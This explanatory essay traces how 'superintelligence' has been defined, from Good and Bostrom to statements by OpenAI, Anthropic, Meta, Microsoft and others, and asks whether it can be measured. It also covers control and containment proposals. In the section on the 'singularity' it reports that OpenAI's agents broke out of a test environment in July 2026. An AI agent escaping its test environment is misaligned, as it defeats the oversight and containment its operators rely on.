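# The race to superintelligence: what AI companies mean by the word and whether it can be measured

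## What superintelligence meant before AI companies adopted the word

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI for artificial superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. For most of the idea's history, a small number of mathematicians and philosophers used it to think about where machine progress might lead. AI companies, governments and campaigners now speak of a race to superintelligence, but they use the word for different things. The companies' definitions differ from one another, and in September 2026 President Trump relabelled AI in general as "Super Intelligence", a change that Croxton (2026) explained in *'Super Intelligence'*. This raises the question of whether superintelligence can be measured, so that two people who disagree about whether a machine has it could settle the matter with a test. It also raises the question of how racing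 towards superintelligence affects investment, secrecy and safety commitments, even if nobody can say what would count as reaching it.

AI systems in December 2026 already outperform people at a good deal of expert work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that AI systems have moved Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, and generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. The paper describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. It also estimates that "effective compute", which is computing power with better algorithms counted as extra chips, grows about tenfold a year.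 Each year, hardware per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times more efficient, which multiplies to 11.25 and is rounded down. The paper leaves open whether ability grows at a similar pace.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom reprints the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the term widely known, and thinks Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of what would happen after such a machine was built.

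Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design machines better than itself, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People tend to leave out that condition when they repeat the passage. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* stops just before it, which makes the statement read as an unconditional promise.

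The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought one would probably be built within the twentieth century, but none was. His prediction about the method was closer. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading models are artificial neural networks. He declined to guess about later machines, since other machines would be designing them.

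Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". His definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but an explosion also depends on how much better the next machine is and how long the work takes, and the definition specifies neither. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and doubles the machine's ability. Good's premises are consistent with at least three outcomes after that. If every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. If every doubling takes a year, ability grows at a constant 100% a year. If every doubling takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements came first, ten doublings take 1,023 years.

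Mathematicians call the first case hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible in principle, but they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity. They add that nobody yet knows where those frictions would set in for AI research. The dispute now has its own literature. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the objections to an explosion into doubts about the growth assumptions, bottlenecks such as computing power or physical experiments, limits on how far a system can improve itself, and criticisms of how people argue about catastrophe.

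### Bostrom's definition

Good's term was replaced by "superintelligence", which owes most of its present meaning to Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is far cleverer than "the best human brains" in almost every field. Bostrom's examples of these fields were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. His 2014 book gave a second definition, which he called tentative, of a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*).

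The two definitions differ, though people often treat them as one. The 1998 definition compares machines with the "best human brains" and names particular fields, while the 2014 definition compares them with "humans", without saying which ones, in whatever domains are "of interest". A machine that comfortably beat an ordinary person at everything but lost to the best specialists in most fields would fail the 1998 definition and, on a generous reading, pass the 2014 one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) draws attention to a passage where Bostrom instead compares machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity", which is a far higher standard.

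Bostrom deliberately left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. In 1998 he allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), posted to a mailing list that August, added a human brain with extra circuitry. In 2014 he granted that whether a superintelligence has experiences might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his subject was the causes and effects of such a system. His definition therefore depends on performance, so anyone trying to measure superintelligence doesn't have to settle what goes on inside the machine first.

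In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies and the scientific community were superintelligences, even though they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that they are worse than a single brain at many things. He gave the example that you can't hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's book, calls the book's definition of superintelligence "provocative but fuzzy" and argues that an intelligence explosion needs only the narrow set of abilities involved in making a system more intelligent. The same point applies to Good's argument. He defined his machine by all intellectual activities but used only one of them, the design of machines. A system that was brilliant at AI research but hopeless at diplomacy or comedy could still set off the process he described. On this view, the worrying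 threshold may be much easier to specify than superintelligence, and a machine could cross it without being superintelligent.

### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his wording for each.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". The simplest case is a whole brain emulation (a working software copy of a human brain) running on fast hardware. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, an emulation could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

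A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Unlike the 1998 position, this definition allows a group to qualify in principle, but today's groups cannot, because they are among the existing systems that a superintelligence must outperform. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, from AISafety.info, explains that corporations therefore resemble a collective superintelligence but are not capable enough to be one.

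A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The gap between it and people would be like the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would not produce a geometry proof even in a thousand years, and there may be problems that people could not solve however long they had.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, gave an everyday example in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. She then considered how increasing each kind of ability would affect the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. She could not see how to multiply quality by ten. Speed therefore has a natural unit, and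 the members of a collective can be counted, though Grace found little evidence on how much each extra member adds. Quality has no unit, even though it is probably what most people have in mind when they imagine a superintelligence.

Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three would be able to do the same things. Until then, they would perform very differently on tests.

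### Neighbouring terms

Four other ideas turn up in the same conversations, and much confusion comes from swapping them for superintelligence.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues take that human to be the median one. They point out that because current models already exceed people at many things, the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks rather than human-level at all of them. The border between AGI and superintelligence therefore depends on how many tasks people can still do at least as well as the machine, and how far it surpasses them at the rest. Bostrom doubted that progress would pause at human level. In his book, he compares it to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station.

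Computers have outperformed people in single domains for decades. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat leading Go players, and the company's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues don't count either DeepMind system as a superintelligence because each works in only one domain. Bostrom, however, allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence, and Erler and Müller apply that label to Deep Blue. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) objects that this usage corrupts the original definition, and proposes "savant" for any system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, including a pocket calculator. In the paper's illustration of 20 domains, a savant beats humans in two and a superintelligence beats them in 17. The numbers are invented to show the contrast, but there is no agreed name for a system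 between the two, such as one that beats humans in nine or twelve domains.

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, while explaining a grantmaker's interest in AI risk, to mean AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky, *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*). LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes the term from AGI and superintelligence, which refer to what a system can do rather than its effect on the world. Many AI systems that each excel at one narrow task might remake an economy without any of them being superintelligent, while a superintelligence that its owners kept switched off would change very little. Economists could in time confirm a transformation from ordinary statistics, but only after it had happened, which is late for most of the purposes people have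 in mind.

Recursive self-improvement is a newer name for Good's mechanism, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. The term describes a route to superintelligence, not a level of ability. Genewein and colleagues list it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, and joining many AI systems into collectives. These routes can run in parallel. A company could reach superintelligence mostly through scale, and a self-improving system could stall well short of it. Weak forms of recursive self-improvement plausibly exist already, for instance where models produce or select training data for their successors, so evidence that AI speeds up AI research is not yet evidence that superintelligence is near.

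### What it takes to make a vague word measurable

An operational definition names a procedure by which different observers would reach the same verdict. The idea owes its name to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who took it to an extreme in 1927 when he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces how physicists and philosophers first took up this view as a theory of meaning.

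Everyone knows roughly what "drunk" means, but two witnesses can disagree about whether the same driver was drunk. Lawmakers in England and most American states therefore set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, so that the police and the defence can read the same result. But the test measures alcohol, while the original worry was bad driving. A practised drinker slightly over the limit may steer better than an exhausted novice slightly under it, and a driver on sedatives passes. If Bridgman were strictly right that a concept means only the operations used to measure it, "over the limit but not really drunk" would be a contradiction, yet it is a sensible thing to say and sometimes true. It seems better to treat the number as a stand-in that people adopt because it ends arguments, while remaining free to criticise how well it fits the original worry.

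Early writers on superintelligence had numbers for hardware, the part that anyone could measure. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by about 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and arrived at roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, working from the retina, had got 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputers passed the larger figure in the 2010s, but this did not show whether a machine could reason as well as a person. Bostrom had not said it would, since he held that software was needed as well.

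In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2025) objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension, so that any two minds can be ranked, as two people can be by height. If intelligence has many dimensions, one system can be ahead of another on some and behind on others, and neither can be called more intelligent until someone decides how much each dimension counts.

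An operational definition of superintelligence would therefore have to specify the tasks, the humans to compare against, the margin by which the machine must outperform them, and the share of tasks on which it must do so. Bostrom's 2014 wording for these is, respectively, "domains of interest", "humans", "greatly" and "virtually all". That was precise enough for a philosopher asking what might happen if superintelligence existed, but it is too vague for deciding whether a particular company has built it.

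## How AI companies define superintelligence

Between 2023 and 2026 most of the leading AI companies published something about superintelligence, usually a blog post or a speech by the chief executive. Few of them set out to define it, but their statements may still indicate what Bostrom's wording left vague, which is what tasks the machine must do, which humans it must outperform, and by how much. It also matters whether the company expects the machine to act on its own and whether the company offers any test for superintelligence.

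### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI's charter had defined AGI in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The three leaders gave no way to tell when a system had become dramatically more capable than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out at the time that they had not specified the term.

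They also forecast that within ten years AI systems might surpass experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the biggest companies of the day. Economists know how to measure what a corporation produces, but that measures volume, not skill. If an insurer replaced its entire staff with a hundred thousand copies of a competent AI clerk, the copies would match the output of a large corporation, but no copy would be better than an expert at anything. A definition based on this forecast would therefore have to rely mostly on the claim about expert skill, which the forecast gives no way to measure.

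Altman and his colleagues mostly avoided the problem of defining superintelligence when they proposed how to regulate it. They called for an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee any project above a threshold of capability "or resources like compute". Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without agreeing on what intelligence is. A compute threshold would be a proxy for dangerous capability, much as the blood-alcohol limit is a proxy for impaired driving.

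Two months later the company founded a team to work out how to control systems "much smarter than us". Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI explained that it had written "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level". Existing methods of training AI to behave well rely on people judging its work, and OpenAI expected that people would no longer be able to do this reliably once a system was much smarter than they were. OpenAI did not propose that point as a definition of superintelligence, but an evaluator could try to find it, for instance by planting known errors in an AI's work and counting how many the human reviewers catch.

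Altman's personal writing is looser. In September 2024 he thought superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else and said humanity was close to building superintelligence, but he did not define it. He also wrote that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived because hundreds of millions of people rely on it, a sense in which an electricity grid is also powerful.

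Altman gave a more exact standard on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast in December 2025. He suggested that a superintelligence could do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large scientific laboratory. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, which the company announced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), kept the comparison with AI-assisted people but left out the jobs. Smith, in *OpenAI Publishes 'Intelligence Age' Policy Blueprint for Superintelligence Transition*, quotes its description of AI that can outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI".

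The last clause changes the definition a great deal, and its meaning depends on which AI the humans have. Suppose a mathematician can use the same system she is competing against. She can always tie with it by submitting its answers, and she loses only if she overrules it when it was right or slows it down. On this reading, a system becomes superintelligent at a task when human judgement no longer improves its results. In chess, for some years after computers could beat the world champion, strong players working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but that advantage has since more or less disappeared. If the mathematician has only last year's model, the standard is much lower, and the definition leaves open which standard applies.

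An experimenter could test this by giving the same tasks to the system alone and to experts using it, then checking whether the experts improve the results. That makes this the most testable of OpenAI's definitions, at least for short tasks with checkable answers. The test would be nearly useless for the presidency, because there is only one post, there is no control group, and people argue over the results for decades.

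Journalists who covered the paper tended to omit the clause about humans assisted by AI. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, defined superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) described it as software that can outperform humans "at all kinds of tasks" and added that it does not currently exist. A system that beat every unaided mathematician but lost to mathematicians who were using it would meet Goldman's standard in mathematics but not OpenAI's. If it outperformed unaided humans only in mathematics, it would not meet Bloomberg's standard either.

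OpenAI proposed a numerical measure in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted shared limits on development. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company regards perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ".

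Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and records the probability p that the model had given to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that always gives it 1/5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. To compare scores, companies would have to use the same text, which none of them had trained on, and correct for differences in how they split text into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) explains that the proposal concerns the base model, the model before a company trains it further into an assistant. He thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one tracking measure and thanks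 OpenAI for publishing its own scores, though doing so was somewhat against its interests.

Perplexity may well be useful for comparing one model with another, but nothing on its scale corresponds to a person, which is a problem for a measure of superintelligence. An IQ score, by contrast, ranks someone within a population that has taken the same test. When Buck Shlegeris and colleagues gave people the prediction task in 2022, the people did worse than even small language models of the day. By perplexity, then, machines overtook humans years ago, when they still failed at many things that people find easy. Judging whether a model is superintelligent relative to people therefore requires another measurement besides perplexity.

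Altman and Brockman seem to have partly recognized this. Constantin reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which was also the concern in 2023, but that they did not propose where to set it or who would check it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary under the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since the proposal does name a metric, although it will not limit anything until a threshold is set.

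### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed description of any of these companies, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "superintelligence" in it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that he found "AGI" an imprecise term with science-fiction baggage, and chose "powerful AI" instead. By this he meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, asking questions when it needs to. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

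Under this definition, AI would surpass people mostly through its speed and number of copies. Even a million copies running at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, though each would only have to be somewhat better than a Nobel laureate. Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence is far more extreme.

Amodei also listed things such a model could do, including proving unsolved mathematical theorems and writing extremely good novels. The first has happened, since Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) mentions the proof among the events that had just unsettled the industry. According to the account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude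 pulled ahead near the end, so the case is better evidence of ability than of independence. Nobody has a comparable way to certify that a novel is extremely good. Two people could accept Amodei's description and still disagree about whether it now applies, because "most relevant fields" includes some where a computer can check the answer and others where the answer depends on critics' judgment.

### Multiples and stages

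Other executives have set a higher standard, in much less detail. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator in June 2025 that he defined digital superintelligence as smarter than any human at anything. Google DeepMind researchers had used a similar definition in 2023 for the top level of a scale of AI ability. A claim that a machine meets Musk's definition is easy to refute, because one person who still beats the machine at one task is enough. A machine that had cured most diseases would fail if one person could still write better poems.

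Musk has since adopted a vaguer word, "singularity". After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, he wrote "We are in the Singularity", and Altman had used nearly the same words in an interview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked the analyst Brian Jackson about this claim, and he disagreed. Jackson argued that although the agents had escaped, they were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. In his view, the singularity also requires an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Altman thinks it happens "bit by bit" while people remain in control, so he and Jackson could disagree for years about whether the same events count.

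Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is the only one of these executives to give a ratio. In October 2023 he predicted artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than humans within twenty years. By June 2024 he expected it within about ten years. The figure has no unit. If it refers to speed, Bostrom's example of a brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain qualifies exactly. If it refers to the number of minds at work, any company with 10,000 employees also qualifies. If it refers to quality, Katja Grace's problem with the baker applies, since nobody knows how to make a cake 10,000 times better.

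In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, said AI would first learn from humans, then assist them by acting on its own, and finally surpass them by improving itself. He treated AGI as a certainty and as the beginning of this development, with superintelligence at the end. Because his final stage includes both a level of ability and a way of reaching it, it isn't clear whether he would count an AI as superintelligent if it reached that level through bigger models without any self-improvement.

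### Products and purposes

These statements, however vague, all describe what a machine can do, while Meta and Microsoft have mostly written about what superintelligence would be for.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" because the company had seen its systems begin to improve themselves, slowly. He described an assistant that would help people achieve their goals, create things, have adventures and be better friends. It would run on devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He believed others in the industry wanted instead to direct superintelligence towards "automating all valuable work". He did not compare superintelligence with human ability or specify how far it would have to exceed it. A device could do some of what he described, such as reminding people of their friends'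 birthdays, without being smarter than any person.

On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. This definition describes a capability and is about as strict as Musk's. Almost nothing Meta could plausibly ship soon would meet it, although a very modest product could fit the description in his public letter. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked in her headline why the pitch felt so underwhelming. The difference between the two descriptions may be part of the reason.

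*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay by the head of Microsoft's superintelligence team, also gives two versions. Mustafa Suleyman first writes that if AGI matches human performance at all tasks, superintelligence goes far beyond it, and that such a system would probably keep improving because it had learned how to learn. He then says Microsoft is building something else, which he calls humanist superintelligence. It would tend to be specific to a domain and have limited autonomy, and Microsoft is not designing it "to beat all humans at all tasks".

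By the first definition, the second thing isn't a superintelligence. Suleyman's main example is medicine, where he expects "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics". Expert level is only the baseline that a superintelligence must exceed in Bostrom's 1998 definition, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* would call a system that excels in only one field a savant. Suleyman also reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system did far better than doctors on difficult published cases, so he has more in mind than matching experts. Narrowing the ambition to a single field also made it measurable. Medicine is the only case in these documents where a company names a task, a group of humans and a score.

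Suleyman narrows superintelligence to systems confined to a domain because he thinks they pose a less severe containment problem. He argues that no one has a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman's *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025) briefly defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to" humanity. These criteria concern the relationship between the machine and its owners, so if two companies had identical systems and only one kept control of its copy, only that copy might count as a humanist superintelligence.

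Critics can check a capability definition by testing whether the machine outperforms the people chosen for comparison. A company can fail to live up to a stated purpose, but no test score would show whether Meta had built an AI for personal empowerment.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. did not define superintelligence in its founding statement. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started the company that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024), published a few months later, gives the broad meaning of the word as anything more intelligent than humans, but notes that a more detailed definition is harder. Because the company planned to sell nothing else first, it needs a definition to determine when its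 product is finished.

Sutskever came closer to a definition in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared such a system to a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, a brilliant and eager student who knows little at first but can learn to do any job. The capability he described is the ability to learn. When first finished, the system might be worse at accounting than a mediocre accountant and worse at law than a mediocre lawyer. It would not yet meet any of the other definitions here, though it might meet them some months later if its makers changed nothing except what it had studied. A test of it would have to measure how fast it learned unfamiliar work.

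| Company and date | Tasks | Compared with | Margin | Must it act on its own? | Test offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Most domains, in a forecast | AGI; experts; a large corporation | "Dramatically" above AGI | Unclear; its AGI is "highly autonomous" | None, but suggests tracking compute |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Not specified | The smartest humans with AI to help | Any | Not specified | None; perplexity proposed in November 2026 |
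| Anthropic, October 2024 ("powerful AI") | Most relevant fields | A Nobel Prize winner | Smarter, and 10 to 100 times faster | Yes, for up to weeks | Examples, such as proving unsolved theorems |
| xAI (Musk), June 2025 | Anything | Any human | Any | Not specified | None |
| SoftBank (Son), 2023 and 2024 | Not specified | Humans | 10,000 times | Not specified | None |
| Alibaba (Wu), September 2025 | Not specified | Humans | Any | Yes, it improves itself | None |
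| Meta, public letter, July 2025 | Personal goals, creativity, friendship | Nobody | None | Not specified | None |
| Meta, investor call, July 2025 | Everything | Human intelligence | Any | Not specified | None |
| Suleyman at Microsoft, general meaning, November 2025 | All tasks | Human performance | "Far beyond" | Expected to keep improving itself | None |
| Suleyman at Microsoft, "humanist" version | Chosen domains | Experts, in medicine | Expert level or better | No, autonomy is limited | Published diagnostic cases |
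| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Not specified | Nobody | None | Not specified | None |

No two rows agree, and the companies could not use them to settle a dispute with one another. A system that did every intellectual job slightly better than the best human would satisfy Musk and Zuckerberg's investors. It would not meet Suleyman's general meaning, which requires far exceeding human performance. Nobody could tell whether it satisfied Son. Whether it satisfied OpenAI would depend on what happened when the best humans were allowed to use it.

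### From AGI to superintelligence

For most of the past decade, companies announced AGI as their goal and treated superintelligence as something that might follow. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025* notes that OpenAI had used the word "superintelligence" for several years when discussing risks. In January 2025 Altman made it an aim, writing that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and that the company was turning to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" (quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s ambitious leap toward superintelligence*). He associated superintelligence, a word previously used in warnings about human extinction, with a "glorious future". AIwire's *OpenAI Sets Ambitious Course Toward Superintelligence* (2025) called Altman's claim audacious.

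Meta soon followed, putting its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025. That August, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft announced its superintelligence team in November, after its renegotiated contract with OpenAI had removed limits on what it could build. Even then, superintelligence and AGI were not always distinguished. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the launch as an attempt to catch up in a race to build artificial general intelligence.

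One explanation is that the companies' goal really did change. As AI improved, AGI came to seem close or even already passed, and companies needed a name for what lay beyond it. OpenAI's own definitions give this some support. The charter sets the bar at a machine that outperforms "humans" at most valuable work, while the 2026 paper sets it at one that outperforms the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI, which is plainly harder. The 2023 footnote had drawn the distinction well before the word "superintelligence" became fashionable. By late 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that its models outperformed the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, although their abilities were still "spikey".

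OpenAI's official goal has not changed, though, which suggests that its target has not moved. OpenAI (2026) still gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity in its public policy agenda of June 2026, and repeated this in September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The first practical goal in the September document is an automated AI researcher. This is broader than the 2023 goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" for work on safety, but it is recognisably the same sort of project.

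Musk is a clearer example of someone applying an old standard to a new term. In April 2024 he told the investor Nicolai Tangen that if AGI meant an AI smarter than the smartest human, it would probably arrive within two years. Fourteen months later he described superintelligence in almost the same way, adding the words "at anything".

The other explanation is that the word is branding. It sounds larger than AGI, it had fewer established definitions for critics to hold a company to, and it suits an audience of investors and recruits. Several observers read Altman this way. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?*, a 2026 Ars Technica column, compares many of his statements to "hustles" or "pitches", and the newsletter essay *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats his post as serious but also meant to persuade. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wrote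 that the 2026 policy paper was communications work providing cover for "regulatory nihilism", as Goldman reports. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI had the most at stake in the conversation it was starting, though she thought the paper deserved serious attention.

A motive to persuade doesn't show that a claim is empty, and people at OpenAI may believe everything the company says about superintelligence. Better evidence of branding is a company keeping the word while lowering the standard for it. Meta's letter does this, and so does Microsoft when it applies "superintelligence" to systems that Suleyman confines to single domains, though Microsoft explained why. OpenAI's written standard rose, so branding can't be the full explanation for its change of wording, though it may help explain why "superintelligence" appears in Altman's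 essays while "artificial general intelligence" stays in the mission statement.

Anthropic is a useful comparison for both explanations. Amodei used the name "powerful AI" for a machine more capable than the AGI in OpenAI's charter, and he described it in more detail than any company that uses the word "superintelligence" has described its own goal. Companies therefore didn't have to adopt that word just because they were aiming higher.

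## Which tasks, which humans and what margin

Almost every company defines superintelligence, in essence, as AI that is better than people, but whether an AI meets that definition can depend on which tasks count, which people it is compared with and how much better it must be. Suppose an AI drafts contracts slightly better than the best lawyer but argues cases in court worse than a first-year law student. It is better than humans at drafting contracts but not at everything lawyers do. Even at drafting, it falls short if it must be far better than the best lawyer, though it easily qualifies if it is compared with the average adult, who has never drafted a contract.

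### DeepMind's levels

Musk's standard resembles the top level of Google DeepMind's scale of AI ability. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans". Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly limited set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Superintelligence is the general version of the "Superhuman" level.

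The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. The rank an AI needs to reach a middle level therefore depends on how many people have the skill. Millions of people write English better than someone at the 99th percentile, but if only 200 people in the world can restore a certain kind of manuscript, someone at the 99th percentile is second or third best. The top level avoids this problem because the AI has to outperform everyone. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the top level as outperforming 100% of "skilled humans", which is effectively the same standard because the best person at a task is always skilled at it.

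The top level sets no minimum margin. A chess program would count as superhuman whether it could only just beat the world champion or never lost to anybody. The standard is weaker still for tasks that people can't do at all. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. If no one can translate whale calls, a device that translates one call in a thousand correctly outperforms every human.

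They leave generality mostly open, without listing the tasks, saying whether some are compulsory, or fixing the proportion a system must pass. They expect that proportion to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are also bad at some things and still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open whether the humans may use tools, including AI tools. In their example, a self-driving car's safety should be compared with that of a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving. OpenAI's 2026 definition allows AI tools, since it compares AI with humans "assisted by AI".

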